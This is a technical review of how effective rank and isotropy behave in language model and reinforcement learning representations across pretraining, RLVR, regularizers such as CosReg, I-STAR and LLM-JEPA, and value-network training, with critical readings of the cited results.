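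To see what the models learn in each phase, Li and colleagues compared the probabilities that Pythia models give to answers from TriviaQA, a factual question set, with those of an "∞-gram" model, which looks up the longest preceding string of tokens that occurs in the training corpus and predicts whatever followed it there. In 89% of cases the string had at most five tokens, so agreement with the ∞-gram model mostly reflects knowledge of short phrases. Agreement peaked towards the end of the expansion and then levelled off. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose mainly during the contraction, while accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases. Li and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA depends more on distant context than SciQ does.

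Across the checkpoints of each of the six models tested, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank, with coefficients between −0.62 and −0.89. The correlation was positive within most families of vision encoders. The negative correlation does not hold throughout pretraining, because accuracy and rank both rose during the expansion. Accuracy grows with training time, so anything that falls over most of the sampled checkpoints will correlate negatively with accuracy. The p-values, as low as $3\times10^{-9}$, rest on the incorrect assumption that successive checkpoints of one run are independent observations.

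Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a small model with linear features and a softmax output. The contraction appeared only when some tokens were more frequent than others, the features had fewer dimensions than there were tokens, and the loss was the usual cross-entropy rather than squared error. Real language models meet all three conditions, so this is a plausible mechanism for the contraction in them.

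Their account of why it happens is incomplete. They derive that each singular value changes at a rate proportional to its own size,

$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt}=g_i\,\sigma_i ,$$

and conclude that new information goes preferentially into dominant directions. But as in the single-layer model of Jing and colleagues, two directions with the same $g_i$ keep their ratio. Effective rank can fall only if $g_i$ is larger for the directions that already dominate. The value of $g_i$ depends on the prediction errors that remain at each moment, and the theorem does not determine how these differ between directions. The evidence for the contraction is therefore the simulation, not the proportionality.

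### What the leading directions contribute

The same paper includes an intervention. Li and colleagues removed the 10 or 50 directions with the most variance from the hidden states, or kept only those directions, and tested the models on SciQ again:

| Model | All directions | Without top 50 | Without top 10 | Only top 50 | Only top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.308 | 0.155 |
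| OLMo-2-1B | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.943 | 0.326 | 0.199 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.906 | 0.893 | 0.327 | 0.202 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.835 | 0.849 | 0.318 | 0.225 |

SciQ questions have four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25. OLMo-2-7B scores barely above that when it keeps only the 50 directions with the most variance, and removing those directions leaves its score unchanged. They are almost useless for this task, much as the largest coordinates in Timkey and van Schijndel's study mattered little for behaviour.

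Li and colleagues infer that performance depends on the full spectrum, but the table supports a narrower claim. One test removes 50 directions out of thousands, while the other keeps only 50, so the necessary information might lie in a few hundred directions of intermediate variance. If removing the top 50 does not reduce performance on SciQ, the model does not need every part of its spectrum for that task.

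This result is a problem for any measure of dimension that depends on shares of variance. In a model with 4,096 dimensions and a power-law spectrum with $\alpha=1$, the top 50 directions hold 51% of the variance. Removing them raises effective rank from about 430 to 2,000 and stable rank from 8.9 to 224. If OLMo-2-7B had this spectrum, removing them would have increased its stable rank 25-fold without changing its SciQ score.

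### After pretraining

Later work on geometric rewards has mostly taken up the finding that effective rank changes differently under different training methods. Li and colleagues measured effective rank in Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from Llama-3.1-8B in three stages. Effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses, and during Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two responses. It then fell steadily during RLVR, the final stage.

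RLVR also reduced the diversity of the model's solutions. The evidence is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. Li and colleagues drew 512 answers per problem and, for a problem with $c$ correct ones, estimated

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{512-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{512}{k}.$$

For large $k$, pass@$k$ gives a lot of credit to rare solutions. A problem with only 2 correct answers among the 512 samples has a pass@16 of 0.06 but a pass@256 of 0.75. On AMC-23, a set of mathematics competition problems, the model after 2,400 steps of RLVR scored higher than the DPO model at $k=16$ but lower at $k=256$. It had become more reliable on some problems but no longer solved others that it used to solve occasionally.

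Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search for solutions. Their data fit equally well with RLVR causing both the lower rank and the loss of solutions. RLVR makes a model's output less varied by raising the probability of responses that earn a reward, and the hidden states that produce this output could become less varied as a result. If so, raising the rank would not bring back the lost solutions.

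The comparison between methods also comes from one sequence of runs. The stages differ in data, length and order as well as objective, and RLVR always starts after two earlier stages have raised the model's rank. However, in the GRPO runs of Huang and colleagues, effective rank over the dataset rose together with validation scores. Contraction under RLVR is therefore a finding about Tülu 3.1 on web text, and it may depend on the model, the inputs or the training recipe.

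For DPO, Li and colleagues offer an explanation by analogy with contrastive training. The DPO loss has the same form as a contrastive loss with one negative example, and contrastive training in vision tends to increase the complexity of representations. The analogy is loose because DPO contrasts the probabilities of two responses rather than two embeddings. Jing and colleagues had also shown that contrastive training can itself cause representations to lose dimensions.

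Li and colleagues also took OLMo-2-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each separately on two sets of conversations, Anthropic-HH and AlpacaFarm. With later checkpoints, the Anthropic-HH version did better on held-out Anthropic-HH text, but its loss on AlpacaFarm text levelled off or got slightly worse. Its win rate against the AlpacaFarm version, as judged by another language model, fell from 14% to 9%. The later checkpoints had a higher effective rank, which Li and colleagues connect with greater sensitivity to the fine-tuning data. But those checkpoints also had more pretraining, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of rank from the effect of pretraining.

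### Falling rank with more solved problems

Reinforcement learning lowered rank while pass@k went up in latent reasoning models, which do their intermediate reasoning in a sequence of vectors instead of text. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained two kinds of these models, COCONUT and CODI, with rewards for correct answers. Each kind had versions built on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

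Standard reinforcement learning needs the probability of each reasoning step, but a step represented as a vector has no probability. SLPO therefore runs each step several times with dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network, and fits a Gaussian to the resulting vectors. It uses the Gaussian's density as the probability. A small extra classifier decides when to stop reasoning.

On three sets of arithmetic word problems, pass@8 and pass@16 improved for every model, with the largest gain from 45.0% to 57.1%. Some of the improvement may come from longer computation, since the original models always took six steps and the trained ones could take up to twelve. CODI on GPT-2 used nearly all twelve.

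You et al. report that "effective rank" fell in every combination of model and dataset. Their formula actually computes stable rank after subtracting the mean. For each of 32 problems per dataset, they sampled 16 reasoning sequences, averaged the vectors across samples at each step, and computed the stable rank of the resulting matrix. Because the matrix has at most six rows and its mean is subtracted, the value cannot exceed 5. Averaging also removes the differences between samples, which pass@k depends on. The measurement therefore describes how the average reasoning sequence moves through the representation space and does not measure how diverse the model's attempts are.

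The cosine distance between consecutive steps was also measured in COCONUT, and it increased. This is compatible with a lower rank. For example, if the vectors alternate between two distant points, every step is large, but all the vectors lie on one line and the stable rank is 1.

This result barely conflicts with that of Li and colleagues, who found falling rank together with reduced diversity, because the two studies used different matrices and different measures. Tülu 3.1 also improved at $k=16$, the largest $k$ in You and colleagues' tests of COCONUT and CODI, and fell behind only when it had many more attempts.

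### Web agents that fail with low and high rank

Gan and colleagues showed more clearly that rank need not track performance. They used GRPO at a range of learning rates to train Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to operate simple web pages. They then passed the same stored inputs through every model, measured effective rank at layer 35, and recorded how often the most likely next token was the same as before GRPO.

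| Model | Success, 4B | Effective rank, 4B | Same top token, 4B | Effective rank, 8B | Same top token, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 49.1% | 9.2 | – | 13.6 | – |
| Learning rate $3\times10^{-6}$ | 52.7% | 10.1 | 100% | 15.1 | 100% |
| Learning rate $1\times10^{-5}$ | 33.3% | 1.2 | 7–50% | 1.9 | 95% |
| Learning rate $2\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0% | 13.9 | 0% | 19.6 | 0% |

At both model sizes, the model that failed completely had the highest rank. At the middle learning rate, the 8B model's rank fell to 1.9, yet it kept 95% of its top predictions. Gan and colleagues report that its success rate was intact, though one 8B run at that learning rate fell from 47.3% before GRPO to 36.4%.

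Effective rank can fall to 1.9 even when the original representation is intact. Suppose 13 directions have equal variance, and training adds another direction with eight times their combined variance. Effective rank falls from 13 to 1.9, although the original 13 directions are unchanged. If the new direction has little effect on later computation, the predictions will hardly change. Gan and colleagues do not report whether this happened in the 8B model, but it would fit the SciQ test, where the directions with the most variance were dispensable.

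For the 4B model, they argue that rank rises and falls with capability. Their evidence for the rise comes from a different set of tasks, on which GRPO raised success from 20% to 42% but rank only from 6.9 to 7.1. Each figure comes from a single checkpoint. The 4B model that failed completely had a rank of 13.9, which contradicts their claim.

They also tested causation by replacing one group of weights at a time in the damaged 4B model with the originals. On tasks of medium difficulty, the damaged model succeeded 11% of the time. Restoring the attention weights raised this to 37%, and restoring the MLP weights raised it to 40%. Restoring random sets of weights, equal in number to the attention weights, gave 19% on average, and restoring the embedding weights, which had changed the most, gave only 14%. This is good evidence about which weights are responsible for the damage, but it doesn't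 show that low rank was the damage, because restoring weights changes everything they compute.

### Weight updates are not representations

Other measurements of rank under reinforcement learning concern the change in the weights. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3-8B by GRPO on hard mathematics problems with LoRA. This method freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns an update

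$$\Delta W=BA,$$

where the inner dimension $r$ of the two factors limits the rank of the update. Accuracy stayed between 73% and 79% for every $r$ from 1 to 64, and then fell to 4.7% at $r=128$ and 2.3% at $r=256$. Kazakov and Javat call this "rank collapse", but what collapses is accuracy.

They computed the effective rank of $\Delta W$ from its squared singular values and averaged it over layers:

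| Maximum rank $r$ | Batch size | Effective rank of the update | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 4.7 | 78.1% |
| 64 | 256 | 8.9 | 6.0% |
| 64 | 128 | 10.3 | 8.7% |
| 64 | 64 | 13.8 | 73.1% |
| 256 | 64 | 18.0 | 2.3% |

The failed run with $r=256$ had a higher effective rank than the working run with $r=64$. The update's effective rank rises steadily down the table, while accuracy goes from good to bad, back to good and then to bad again. Kazakov and Javat acknowledge that no threshold on effective rank separates success from failure. They emphasize that the failed run with $r=256$ used only 18 of its 256 possible dimensions, but the working run with $r=64$ also used only about a fifth of its possible dimensions.

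The runs do not isolate rank as a cause either. All values of $r$ used the same learning rate and scaling rule, so the larger ones may have needed different settings. Kazakov and Javat note that another group trained the same base model at $r=128$ without a collapse.

None of these numbers reveals the dimension of the hidden states. If a layer's inputs have covariance $\Sigma_x$, its outputs have covariance

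$$(W_0+\Delta W)\,\Sigma_x\,(W_0+\Delta W)^\top ,$$

which depends on the original weights and the inputs as well as the update. Take ten input directions with variance 1 and let $W_0$ be the identity. An update of rank 1 that multiplies a single direction by 10 reduces the effective rank of the outputs from 10 to 1.6. An update of rank 10 that multiplies every direction by 10 leaves it at 10. Here the low-rank update concentrates the representation and the full-rank update does nothing to its shape.

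### The same outputs with a different spectrum

There is a more basic reason why observing a model's rank cannot establish what the rank does. Let $h$ be the vector that the output layer receives and $W$ that layer's weights. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$Wh=(WA^{-1})(Ah).$$

Replacing the hidden state $h$ by $Ah$ and the output matrix $W$ by $WA^{-1}$ leaves every token probability unchanged, but changes the covariance of the hidden states from $\Sigma$ to $A\Sigma A^\top$. If $\Sigma$ has full rank, choosing $A=\Sigma^{-1/2}$ makes all eigenvalues equal and maximizes effective rank. Choosing an $A$ that stretches one direction enough brings effective rank close to 1. Two models can therefore have the same token probabilities, and so the same pass@k, even if one has the maximum effective rank and the other has an effective rank close to 1.

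Training doesn't arrive at one of these equivalent models at random, so rank can still be a useful sign of what training has done. Rank may also affect later training and probing, because gradient descent takes different steps from $W$ and $WA^{-1}$, and a regularized probe fitted to $Ah$ differs from one fitted to $h$. But the fall in rank during RLVR cannot by itself explain the loss of diversity. Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational". Rewards meant to reverse the contraction rest on the assumption that it causes some of the harm. Testing that assumption would require training the same model on the same data with and without pressure on its spectrum, then checking whether the rare solutions survive.

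## Experiments that change the geometry of language models by a loss term

Several groups have changed how isotropic language models' vectors are, either by transforming the finished vectors or by adding a term to the training loss. More isotropy clearly helps in tasks that compare vectors by cosine similarity. The effects are smaller when a trained layer takes the vectors as input, and fine-tuned classifiers often did slightly better with less isotropy.

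### A penalty on the cosine

Gao and colleagues designed their regularizer, now called CosReg, to widen the cone of token vectors in the output layer. If $\hat w_v$ is the vector of token $v$ scaled to unit length and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, CosReg adds

$$\frac{\gamma}{V^2}\sum_v\sum_{u\neq v}\hat w_v^\top\hat w_u=\frac{\gamma}{V^2}\Big(\Big\lVert\sum_v\hat w_v\Big\rVert^2-V\Big)$$

to the loss. With $\gamma=1$, the test perplexity of a recurrent language model on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, fell from 65.8 to 64.1. A transformer's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 27.3 to 28.4 for English to German and from 31.0 to 31.9 for German to English.

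The right-hand side shows that the penalty depends only on the sum of the unit vectors. If half the tokens had the vector $u$ and the other half had $-u$, the penalty would be at its minimum even though all the vectors lay on one line. Gao and colleagues did find that the singular values of the token matrix became more even. But a smaller common mean could produce the same change unless the mean is subtracted first.

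Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, later proved that the cone can still form under this penalty. *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control* (Huang, Huang and colleagues) directly guides the singular values towards a slowly decaying distribution.

### Sentence vectors compared by cosine

Benchmarks for semantic textual similarity (STS) contain pairs of sentences that people have rated for similarity in meaning. A model scores high if the cosines between its sentence vectors rank the pairs in the same order as the ratings. Sentence vectors made by averaging BERT's hidden states score poorly.

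*On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) introduced BERT-flow, which leaves BERT unchanged and trains an invertible network to map BERT's sentence vectors to a standard Gaussian. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) instead uses whitening, which needs no training and transforms the finished sentence vectors so that their covariance matrix becomes the identity. Hua and colleagues built the same kind of transformation into their image networks.

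*SimCSE* (2021) trains the encoder itself with a contrastive loss. It encodes each sentence twice with different random dropout and treats the two vectors as a matching pair. On seven STS datasets, the average rank correlation (times 100) was 56.7 for averaged BERT vectors, 66.6 for BERT-flow, 66.3 for whitening and 76.3 for SimCSE.

Whitening matches only the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, yet it does almost as well as mapping the full distribution to one. SimCSE's loss flattens the singular values, but isotropy alone does not explain its further gain. According to the paper, the key to its success is the agreement between the two encodings of a sentence.

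Representations can also be made isotropic with fewer dimensions. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) describes a version of whitening that reduces the number of dimensions and often improves retrieval. *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval* (2022) applies flows and whitening to document search. *REZE* (2026), a regularizer for adapting text encoders to specialist fields, more than tripled a measure of isotropy on finance and code benchmarks and more than doubled it on chemistry.

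### Why a trained classifier needs isotropy less

Suppose a sentence vector has one coordinate of ±10 that reflects how common its words are, and four coordinates of ±3 that reflect its meaning. All five are uncorrelated and average zero over the corpus. Compare the sentence $a=(10,3,3,3,3)$ with $b$, which has the same meaning but rarer words, and $c$, which has the opposite meaning but equally common words:

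| Comparison | Cosine before whitening | Cosine after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b=(-10,3,3,3,3)$ | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| $a$ and $c=(10,-3,-3,-3,-3)$ | 0.47 | −0.60 |

Before whitening, word frequency determines which sentences look most similar. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so the four coordinates for meaning outweigh the one for frequency. A classifier that adds up the last four coordinates gives $a$ and $b$ a score of 12 and $c$ a score of −12 before whitening, and it can get the same scores afterward by multiplying its weights by 3. It can also adjust its weights to keep the same scores under any other invertible transformation, as a language model's output layer can.

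The example matches the reason given for BERT-flow. According to *TSDAE* (2021), which reproduced its results, BERT-flow is meant to correct a bias that word frequency introduces into BERT's sentence vectors. But whitening would make the comparison worse if the large coordinate carried the meaning and the four small ones were noise.

Results also depend on how vectors are compared. The review *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) cites a finding that BERT-flow does worse than averaged BERT vectors when Euclidean distance replaces cosine similarity. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) trains a model to have isotropic token representations and pairs it with a decoding method that avoids tokens whose hidden states have high cosine similarity to earlier ones. Because the decoding method relies on these similarities, the improvement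 in the generated text is not evidence that isotropy helps ordinary next-token prediction.

### I-STAR: one coefficient for more or less isotropy

Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, tested both directions with one loss. Their measure, IsoScore*, scales the vector of eigenvalues to length $\sqrt d$, takes its distance from a vector of ones, and converts this distance to a number between 0 and 1. The steps simplify to

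$$\text{IsoScore}^*=\frac{\mathrm{PR}-1}{d-1},$$

where PR is the participation ratio. I-STAR is therefore a reward or penalty on the participation ratio. In 768 dimensions, a score of 0.1 corresponds to a participation ratio of about 78.

A training batch often has too few tokens to estimate a covariance matrix of this size. I-STAR therefore mixes the batch covariance $\Sigma_X$ with a covariance $\Sigma_S$ from 250,000 token vectors, recomputed after each epoch:

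$$\Sigma_\zeta=(1-\zeta)\Sigma_X+\zeta\Sigma_S,\qquad
L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,(1-\text{IsoScore}^*).$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss. A positive $\lambda$ makes the representations more isotropic, and a negative $\lambda$ makes them less isotropic. Performance on one task was up to 6% lower without the mixing ($\zeta=0$).

Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned ALBERT, BERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks and tried $\lambda$ values of ±1, ±3 and ±5. The best value was negative in all 27 cases. The table gives the change compared with ordinary fine-tuning, in points and averaged over five runs:

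| Task | ALBERT | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two classes (SST-2) | 0.00 | +0.25 | +0.06 |
| Sentiment, five classes (SST-5) | +0.79 | +0.64 | +0.65 |
| Does a text answer a question? (QNLI) | +1.13 | +0.02 | −1.15 |
| Entailment (RTE) | +1.22 | +0.29 | +1.23 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | +0.88 | +0.25 | +0.49 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | −0.01 | −0.08 | +0.10 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | +0.66 | +0.38 | −0.13 |
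| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | −0.16 | +0.29 | +0.53 |
| Finding answers in a text (SQuAD, F1) | +0.01 | +0.74 | +0.46 |

Lowering isotropy improved 21 of the 27 results, and the average gain across all 27 was 0.35 points. Part of this small gain could come from choosing among 24 combinations of $\lambda$ and $\zeta$. The consistent sign is stronger evidence, but it mainly shows that raising isotropy was harmful. After fine-tuning with CosReg on SST-2, the three models' last layers had isotropy scores of 0.004 to 0.007, or participation ratios of about 4 to 6. Scores this low leave little room for a negative coefficient to reduce them, while a positive coefficient can cause large changes.

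The penalty also pools token vectors from all layers. A positive $\lambda$ made mostly the early layers more isotropic, while the later layers stayed highly anisotropic. The experiment therefore does not show how well a model with an isotropic last layer would perform.

STS-B is one of the datasets on which whitening and SimCSE improved results. In this experiment, however, a fine-tuned output layer predicted the similarity rating, and two of the three models did slightly better with less isotropy. This fits the explanation that a trained layer can learn its own weight for each direction.

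Rudman and Eickhoff also cite an argument that isotropy conflicts with clustering. Suppose a representation has 768 coordinates, each with variance 1 within each of two equally common classes, and the class means differ only along one coordinate, by 20. That coordinate's total variance is 101, which lowers the participation ratio from 768 to 69. Isotropy falls even though the other coordinates' variances are unchanged. Whitening would make the clusters hard to detect from distances, but a linear classifier could still separate them equally well.

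CosReg did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in 20 of the 27 cases. It moved the mean of the hidden states but did not raise their isotropy.

### Regularizing while a model learns to predict text

Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, applied both penalties, CosReg and I-STAR, to hidden states during continued pretraining, which trains an existing model further on new text. They adapted nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters to each of ten African languages. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, CosReg lowered the mean cosine by 0.202 and IsoScore by 0.003. I-STAR with $\lambda=1$ lowered the mean cosine by 0.049 but raised IsoScore by 0.027, which in 4,096 dimensions adds about 110 to the participation ratio.

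CosReg nevertheless worked better on the tasks. It marginally improved the larger models, most of all on mathematics problems. Meyer and Buys conclude that separating individual vectors matters more than using all dimensions. Their result gives little support to rewarding the participation ratio, because the penalty that raised it more was less helpful on the tasks.

Negative values of $\lambda$ did not help here, unlike in Rudman and Eickhoff's experiments. The difference may come from the task, since choosing between two classes requires far fewer directions than predicting text.

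Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, found that token vectors within a text are more closely aligned in small models than in large ones. The alignment is strongest before training begins, and pretraining reduces it. Copying a larger model's output probabilities did not reliably remove it. Their dispersion loss spreads the hidden states $h_i$ of the tokens in one sequence and is added up over all layers:

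$$L_{\text{disp}}=\ln\sum_{i\neq j}\exp\Big(-\frac{\theta_{ij}}{\pi\tau}\Big),$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between $h_i$ and $h_j$, and $\tau$ is a temperature. Unlike CosReg, this loss penalizes two opposite clusters. For many tokens, the average term is $(1+e^{-1/\tau})/2$ for two equal, opposite clusters and $e^{-1/(2\tau)}$ for perpendicular vectors. The second is always smaller, although the mean cosine is about zero in both cases.

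Adding the loss throughout pretraining raised the average score on ten language tasks by 1.17 points, or 3.3% of the baseline. This is some of the most direct evidence that spreading the rows of a response matrix can help a language model. But next-token prediction provided a training signal at every position, whereas a reward for correctness depends only on the answer. It is also unclear whether the improvement came from a smaller common mean or a wider spread around it.

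### LLM-JEPA: agreement without a spread term

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, improved language models with a loss that has no variance term at all. It uses pairs that express the same content, such as a description and the matching code:

$$L=L_{\text{next token}}+\lambda\,d\big(\operatorname{Pred}(h_{\text{text}}),h_{\text{code}}\big).$$

Each $h$ is the last token's hidden state at the last layer, and an attention mask prevents either half from attending to the other. The distance $d$ is based on cosine similarity. The predictor is the language model itself, which processes up to four extra tokens after the text.

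| Model and task | Next-token loss only | With the JEPA term |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, regular expressions | 57.29% | 71.46% |
| Gemma-2-2B, regular expressions | 33.65% | 43.12% |
| OpenELM-1.1B, regular expressions | 12.07% | 25.40% |
| OLMo-2-1B, regular expressions | 87.09% | 87.52% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 32.36% | 36.36% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, database queries (Spider) | 47.52% | 50.55% |
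| Llama-3.2-1B, factual questions (NQ-Open) | 20.12% | 21.59% |

Some of the largest gains may reflect better formatting. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often failed to end its regular expressions properly and scored 35.77%. Adding the JEPA term raised its score to 63.57%.

When next-token prediction was removed from the loss, the model produced only empty outputs. Replacing the JEPA term with InfoNCE lowered accuracy to 34.40%, well below ordinary fine-tuning. That run used a standard temperature and was not tuned separately, so InfoNCE might still work if it pushed examples apart less strongly.

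Huang, LeCun and Balestriero attribute the gains from the JEPA term to a simpler mapping between text and code. They infer that the differences $h_{\text{text}}-h_{\text{code}}$ lie in a narrow subspace, because the 100 largest singular values of these differences averaged 342 after ordinary fine-tuning and 17 with the JEPA term and no extra tokens. But absolute singular values also fall if the vectors become shorter or the pairs move closer together, even if the number of directions stays the same. The cosine in the JEPA term doesn't constrain the vectors' length, so only normalized singular values could support the inference.

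*ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) reports further gains on four datasets from replaying stored training pairs. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) adapts the method to language models that generate text by filling in masked tokens, and reports single-digit gains on GSM8K and Spider.

### Gaussian regularizers for text

Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, trained a text encoder only to predict the representations of masked words, not the words themselves. On 100,000 sentences, its effective rank collapsed and its vectors became nearly parallel, despite a stop-gradient and a slowly updated target network. The same collapse occurred with five random samples of sentences. A comparable image model kept its rank, but it differed in architecture and size. Dinh and Vo had also chosen a training schedule that made the collapse observable.

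Their explanation is that a gap in a sentence often has several good completions. Suppose two are equally likely and have target vectors at +1 and −1 along some direction. The best single prediction under squared error is 0, with an error of 1. The encoder can reduce that error to 0 by giving both completions the same vector. Next-token prediction avoids this pressure to merge the vectors because it can assign a probability to each completion.

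SIGReg can discourage the encoder from merging its vectors, but it does not make the completion predictable. It constrains the distribution over all texts rather than the distribution for a given context, so the error of 1 remains as long as the vectors of the two completions stay apart. *ATMA* (2026) gives next-token prediction a weight of 0.99 and its regularizers a weight of 0.01. One regularizer is SIGReg. A variant that needs less compute only compares the covariance of randomly projected token vectors with the identity matrix.

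*Asymmetric Within-Document Predictive Learning for Scientific Document Representation* (2026) applies SIGReg to an encoder for scientific papers after scaling every vector to unit length. Vectors of equal length cannot follow a Gaussian distribution exactly, so the regularizer encourages them to spread evenly over a sphere. This target is more relevant for document search by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length.

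## Feature rank in reinforcement learning agents

Researchers first studied rank under reinforcement learning in small agents that play video games or control simulated robots. Training can shrink such an agent's representation until the agent no longer responds to what it observes. Several remedies help, but most have effects besides raising rank, and agents with higher-rank representations often score no better.

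At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its return is the total reward over an episode. In this literature, "features" are the outputs of the last hidden layer. Their rank is the rank of a dataset matrix with one row of features for each state in a batch.

### Value networks that learn from their own predictions

A value network $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return after action $a$ in state $s$. In Q-learning it trains towards the target

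$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{old}}(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, $\gamma$ a discount just below 1 and $Q_{\text{old}}$ an earlier copy of the same network. Learning from one's own predictions in this way is known as bootstrapping.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained value networks on gridworlds, Atari games and simulated robots. Some agents learned online, by acting, and others offline, from a fixed set of recorded play. They measured feature rank as the smallest number of leading singular values that make up 99% of their total. This rank fell in every domain after an initial period. In offline Atari training it often ended between 20 and 100, out of 512 dimensions, and returns generally fell with it. Taking more gradient steps per step of new experience made both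 declines worse.

Feature rank still declined when the network was restarted from random weights before each round of targets, but training on observed returns instead of bootstrapped targets prevented the decline. This is good evidence that bootstrapping causes the fall in rank, but it does not show that the fall in rank causes the poor returns.

The paper's theory is weaker than these controls. In its first model, $k$ rounds of bootstrapping multiply the rewards by $M_k=I+S+\dots+S^{k-1}$, where $S$ combines the discount, the environment's transitions and the regularizing effect of training. If $S$ has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1, those of $M_k$ start out equal and approach 10 and 1.11. The spectrum becomes less even, but only up to a limit, because $M_k$ converges to the matrix for the exact solution. The model therefore explains a decline but not a collapse, and it describes $M_k$ rather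 than the features. A second model, which uses deep linear networks, assumes that each round of training penalizes rank.

To counter the decline, Kumar and colleagues added a penalty on the largest and smallest singular values of the feature matrix, with a weight of 0.001:

$$L_p=\sigma_{\max}^2-\sigma_{\min}^2 .$$

It generally raised the rank, but its effect on Atari scores depended on the setting. DQN is the standard deep Q-learning agent, CQL is designed for offline data, and Rainbow combines several improvements to DQN.

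| Training | Agent | Median change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, 5% of the data | DQN | +74.5% |
| Offline, 5% of the data | CQL | +14.1% |
| Online, with extra gradient steps | Rainbow | +20.6% |
| Online, with extra gradient steps | DQN | −11.5% |

The penalty used by Kumar and colleagues is the most direct test of raising rank in these agents. In offline training, it improved DQN on all 16 games and CQL on 11. But the penalty also favors small features, since halving every feature cuts it to a quarter without changing the rank. Some of the gain could therefore come from keeping the features small. Kumar and colleagues themselves say that the penalty treats a symptom.

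### Capacity loss and InFeR

An agent's targets change as it improves, so its network must keep learning new functions. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) studied how networks lose this ability. In one experiment, they trained networks to reproduce the outputs of 30 random networks, one after another, on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Small networks fitted each later target less well, but for networks with around a million parameters, training on earlier targets helped with later ones. Atari agents became modestly worse at fitting random targets in most games.

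Their feature rank counts the singular values of $\Phi/\sqrt n$ above a fixed threshold, where $\Phi$ contains the features of $n=5{,}000$ states. Unlike Kumar and colleagues' measure, it falls when all the features shrink together. Shrinking is a risk in games with few rewards, where predicting zero is nearly always right. The rank declined consistently only in these games.

On games that Rainbow plays below human level, agents with a low feature rank scored less than half the human average, and agents with a high rank tended to score more. On a version of Pong with sparser rewards, one agent started to learn only after its rank recovered. Lyle and colleagues conclude that a high enough rank is necessary for progress but does not guarantee it. The evidence that it is necessary is thin, because an agent that happens to find some rewards gets more varied targets, which could raise both its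 rank and its score.

Their remedy, Initial Feature Regularization or InFeR, adds ten linear outputs $g_i$ to the features and ties them to the values they had before training:

$$L_{\text{InFeR}}=\mathbb E_x\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big(g_i(x;\theta)-100\,g_i(x;\theta_0)\big)^2 .$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the initial weights, and the factor of 100 amplifies the initial outputs. InFeR tended to raise feature rank, and it improved Rainbow overall on 57 Atari games. The gains were largest on games where Rainbow had been weak. On Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, an agent that had never scored began to score, although its exploration method was no better. InFeR slowed learning on some other games, such as Asteroids, but doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed the slowdown.

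Lyle and colleagues also tested whether giving the last layer more directions to use was enough to improve performance. They appended the outputs of a fixed random network to the features, but the agents did no better than ordinary Rainbow. They infer that InFeR works by stabilizing the training of the whole network. InFeR also differs from a reward for spread because it requires each $g_i$ to remain a particular function of the state, so arbitrary variation does not meet the requirement.

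### A correlation that depends on the sweep

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, used Kumar and colleagues' measure to test whether rank predicts returns across many more settings. They trained offline agents on Atari, a suite of small control problems and a three-dimensional navigation task. On Atari, higher rank correlated with higher returns when they used one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates. When they added more models and settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed.

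Much of the loss of rank comes from the activation function. A ReLU unit is "dead" if it outputs zero for every state, in which case it contributes nothing and usually receives no gradient. A layer with $D$ units, $\eta$ of which are dead, has rank at most $D-\eta$. High learning rates cause units to die, and rank and returns then fall together.

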